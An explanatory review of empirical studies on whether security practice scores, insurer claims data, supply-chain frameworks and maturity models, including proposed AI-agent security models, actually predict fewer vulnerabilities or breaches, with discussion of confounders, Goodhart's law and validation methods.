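*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared the OpenSSF Scorecard totals of 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported in them. Packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Each extra point on Scorecard's ten-point scale was associated with an additional half a vulnerability, although the score explained only 4% of the variation.

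Popularity may be one reason. On average, 427 other packages depended directly on each package in the sample, so many people had cause to look for flaws. The sample also contained only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it excluded careful projects that had none.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the comparison with 146,951 JavaScript packages, including some without vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities that were open at the time, and adjusted for each project's age, size, contributors, dependencies and downloads. This time, packages with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities. The result held when they matched packages that scored above the median with similar ones below it.

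The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Zahan and Williams report 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but their type of model uses logarithms, so a coefficient of −1.4 would mean about 75% fewer. They also describe the total score as an average of all Scorecard's checks, including one for unfixed vulnerabilities. If they used that total unchanged, a package with many unfixed vulnerabilities would have a lower score by definition.

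Packages with higher scores, however, took about 75 days longer than matched packages with lower scores to replace dependencies with known flaws. The overall average was 1,085 days. High scores were associated with faster replacement in larger, newer projects with more contributors, but slower replacement in smaller, older ones. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may add work that small teams struggle to handle.

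Code review was associated with more open vulnerabilities, which Zahan and Williams attribute to reviewers finding more of them. That may be right, but if researchers credit a practice with preventing vulnerabilities when the count is low and with finding them when it is high, no result could count against the practice. Researchers need a separate measure of how well each organisation detects vulnerabilities.

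### How a safer organisation can look worse

Here are two invented companies of the same size:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual break-ins in a year | 20 | 10 |
| Share the company detects | 25% | 80% |
| Break-ins it reports | 5 | 8 |

A company with half as many break-ins as another can still report 60% more if it detects a larger share of them. Most security maturity models reward monitoring, so companies at higher levels will tend to look worse when compared by reported breaches.

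One solution is to measure detection directly by staging 20 harmless break-ins at each company. If Company A notices five (25%) and Company B notices 16 (80%), researchers can divide each company's reported breaches by its detection rate (5 / 0.25 and 8 / 0.80) to recover the true totals of 20 and 10. This works only if the staged break-ins are about as hard to notice as real ones. Researchers could instead count only incidents that no victim can miss, such as ransom demands, but they would overlook quiet thefts, including most thefts of model weights.

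Size causes a similar problem. A large company has more computers to attack and more money to steal, but it can also afford a more mature security programme. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes research on web hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Tens of security indicators explained another 3%. Attackers also choose their targets, so banks can spend heavily on security and still suffer many incidents. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* how factors like these make simple correlations between security and harm spurious.

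### A survey of Israeli firms

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to separate cause from effect. They used a compulsory government survey that asked firms which of 20 security precautions they took and whether they had dealt with a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Their sample was 993 firms that knew of a government security directive from June 2017.

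In a simple comparison that adjusted for firm size and industry, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. This is probably because firms added precautions after suffering an attack or when they expected one.

Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many precautions a firm takes but does not otherwise affect its chance of an incident. Their variable was whether the firm had fully implemented the 2017 directive, since most firms that did so had probably acted well before the incidents in the survey. With this correction, each extra precaution *lowered* the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the firms most at risk, adopting six basic precautions, such as two-factor login and prompt updates, cut the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

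This is some of the best evidence that security practices reduce incidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the six basics runs from about 81 points lower to 5 points higher. The correction could also overstate the benefit, because firms that follow government directives may be careful in ways the survey did not ask about. But the survey also counted attempted attacks that staff had to handle, and careful firms probably notice more of those, which could make the benefit look smaller than it is.

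The survey measured how many precautions firms took but did not assign the firms a maturity level. Gandal and colleagues mention one study closer to this section's question, Toftegaard (2022), which found mixed results on whether ISO/IEC 27001 certification improved the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators.

Before-and-after comparisons are harder to interpret. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) covers 15 organisations that changed their security controls and then had 35% fewer incidents on average. If they made the changes because of an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

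### What insurers' claims show

Insurers know which customers suffered a loss and often what security measures those customers reported. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, combines self-assessments by the broker's clients with claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security practice, the paper divides the probability of an incident among companies without the practice by the probability among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the practice were twice as likely to have an incident.

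| Practice | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings automatically | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Two-factor login for all administrator access | 0.85 | Not given |

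The analysts tested each practice separately, so a ratio may reflect other differences between companies that follow the practice and those that don't. The top result compares 96% of companies with the 4% that lacked a very common safeguard, and those few probably had other problems too. The two patching results also suggest that such differences matter. Fixing critical flaws quickly should help more than fixing high-severity ones, which are less dangerous, yet it has the lower ratio. This is probably because only unusually well-organised companies aim to fix the less urgent flaws within a week.

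Read literally, the last row means companies with two-factor login for administrators had about 18% more incidents. Companies that also used it for remote access and sensitive data had fewer incidents, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that the practice works only when a company applies it everywhere. That is plausible, but the study didn't rule out chance or differences in company size.

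Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports smaller effects. Companies that held regular incident drills were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Drills teach staff how to respond to a break-in, so they are unlikely to prevent many directly. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning also encourages better habits and stronger controls. Insurers can use drills as a sign of a well-run company, whatever explains the link with fewer incidents, but a badly run company might gain little from adding drills alone.

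The same update found that each additional 25% of computers with software for detecting and stopping attacks was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. This supports measuring how many computers have the software instead of only asking whether the organisation uses it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* similarly concludes from its 18 studies that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has it. Two-factor login, for instance, prevented 99% of break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts but was the least effective of eleven controls across whole organisations in Marsh McLennan's data.

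This is the insurance evidence's best argument for maturity models, because the models are meant to grade how consistently a company carries out a practice. It supports the general idea but does not show that any particular set of levels or thresholds is right.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) 29% lower than the market on average over eight years, and attributes this partly to choosing customers carefully and requiring security controls. But an insurer can lower its losses by turning away risky customers without making anybody safer. If the analysts ranked the insurers afresh each year, the top quarter would also look better than the market even if the insurers differed only by luck.

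### Would the frameworks have stopped three famous attacks?

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from the attacks involving SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. Log4j, a Java logging library, had an accidental flaw that attackers exploited widely from December 2021. In XZ Utils, a compression tool, somebody added a backdoor after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust.

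From 106 reports on the attacks, Hamer and colleagues identified 114 techniques that the attackers used. They then worked out which of 73 security tasks, drawn from ten frameworks, would counter those techniques. The table shows what share of the useful tasks five of the frameworks contain:

| Framework | SolarWinds | Log4j | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| BSIMM | 46% | 47% | 48% |
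| S2C2F | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Scorecard | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| SLSA | 8% | 9% | 7% |

SLSA's figures are low because its purpose is narrow, and an organisation could sensibly combine it with a broader framework. But an organisation that did everything in all ten frameworks would still have had gaps, because none of them included supporting the open-source projects a company relies on, scanning development environments for malware and unusual behaviour, or arranging in advance to work with other organisations during an incident.

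The three highest-ranked tasks were restricting access by role, monitoring systems and controlling traffic at network boundaries. These are ordinary security measures, so a company with an excellent score for its supply chain practices could still lack the defences that mattered most in these attacks.

Matching tasks to techniques requires judgement. Hamer and colleagues used four methods, one of them a language model, and generally kept a match only if at least three of them produced it. They did not measure how well the tasks work, so a task that would have stopped an attack counts the same as one that would have slowed it slightly. The percentages therefore show what the frameworks cover, not whether organisations that followed them had fewer breaches.

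### When the indicator improves and security does not

Suppose the company that fine-tunes models on insurance claims promises its managers a bonus if it signs 100% of its models. The easiest way to reach that target is to write a script that signs whatever anyone uploads. The indicator rises from 60% to 100%, but tampered models now automatically get valid signatures too, so the company may be less secure.

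Scorecard once accidentally allowed something similar. Zahan and Williams explain that it used to give full marks for some checks on automated workflows to projects that had no workflows. A project could have improved its score by deleting its workflows. Scorecard now records those checks as inconclusive for projects without workflows.

A measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An indicator such as a maturity level might predict breaches well at first, but stop predicting them once contracts or insurance depend on it. Researchers would therefore have to repeat any validation study done before that point.

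One remedy is to rotate the indicators. AISMM's control objectives are only a sample of what each level involves, so an assessor could draw some of them from a larger pool each year and reveal them on the day of the assessment. Keeping half the objectives the same each year would keep scores comparable. It would also help reveal gaming, since a company that improves only on those is probably preparing for the assessment.

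Assessors can also check claims at random. If a company overstates 10 of its 50 practices and an assessor tests five at random, the chance of testing at least one of the ten is about 69%. If the company overstates only three, the chance falls to 28%. Random checks are therefore much better at deterring widespread exaggeration than at deterring the occasional false claim.

Adversarial testing is the hardest to game, because paperwork will not stop a tester from deploying a tampered model. But the tests have to change, or engineers will learn to block only past attacks. There seems to be little evidence yet on how well any of these remedies works for maturity models.

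### A guide or a predictor?

Defenders of maturity models can reply that the models were never meant to predict breaches, so it is unfair to fault them for not doing so. Naik and colleagues describe a maturity model as a path of development in levels. On this view, a model helps a company find neglected areas and decide what to do next.

This is a reasonable defence of using a model internally, because a board can learn a lot from a profile of the organisation's weak areas without any breach statistics. But it does not justify most of the ways outsiders use levels. If Level 4 does not predict fewer breaches than Level 3, a customer has no security reason to prefer a Level 4 supplier, and a government has little justification for excluding a Level 3 supplier from a contract.

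Companies that use a maturity model as a guide spend money on the assumption that following it will make them more secure. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some companies to follow the model and letting others set their own priorities, then attacking both groups in the same way. If the first group resisted the attacks no better, the model would have failed as a guide too.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends pairing every maturity assessment with an independent measure of outcomes. It argues that a level which correlates with nothing observable is "a description of documentation, not of capability". This standard is fair provided the outcomes include measures such as detection times and the results of test attacks, because a small company may go years without a breach whatever its level.

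### Has anyone tested an AI-specific model?

No maturity model for AI security appears to have been tested against incidents. The expert study planned for SCAMM would not test it against incidents, and AISMM is still based on expert judgement. Naik and colleagues state that they have not yet validated the levels in AgentStripes and propose a study to do so.

They also searched for comparable work and collected 1,659 records on AI agents and related subjects. They found only two other schemes that weight an agent's score by its evidence. Both were industry tools, one from SANS, and neither had peer-reviewed validation.

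The closest result they describe is for CLEAR, which evaluates agents on cost, speed, accuracy, security and reliability. Fifteen people responsible for deploying AI in companies judged which agents were ready to use. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.83 with CLEAR's combined score, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone, but they could be wrong about which agents are secure.

Models that grade products should be easier to test than those that grade organisations, because researchers don't have to wait for a breach. They can install a hundred releases of AI agents in a sandbox, assign their levels and run the same undisclosed attacks on all of them. If agents with three stripes resisted no more attacks than agents with one, AgentStripes' developers would know within weeks that their thresholds needed revising.
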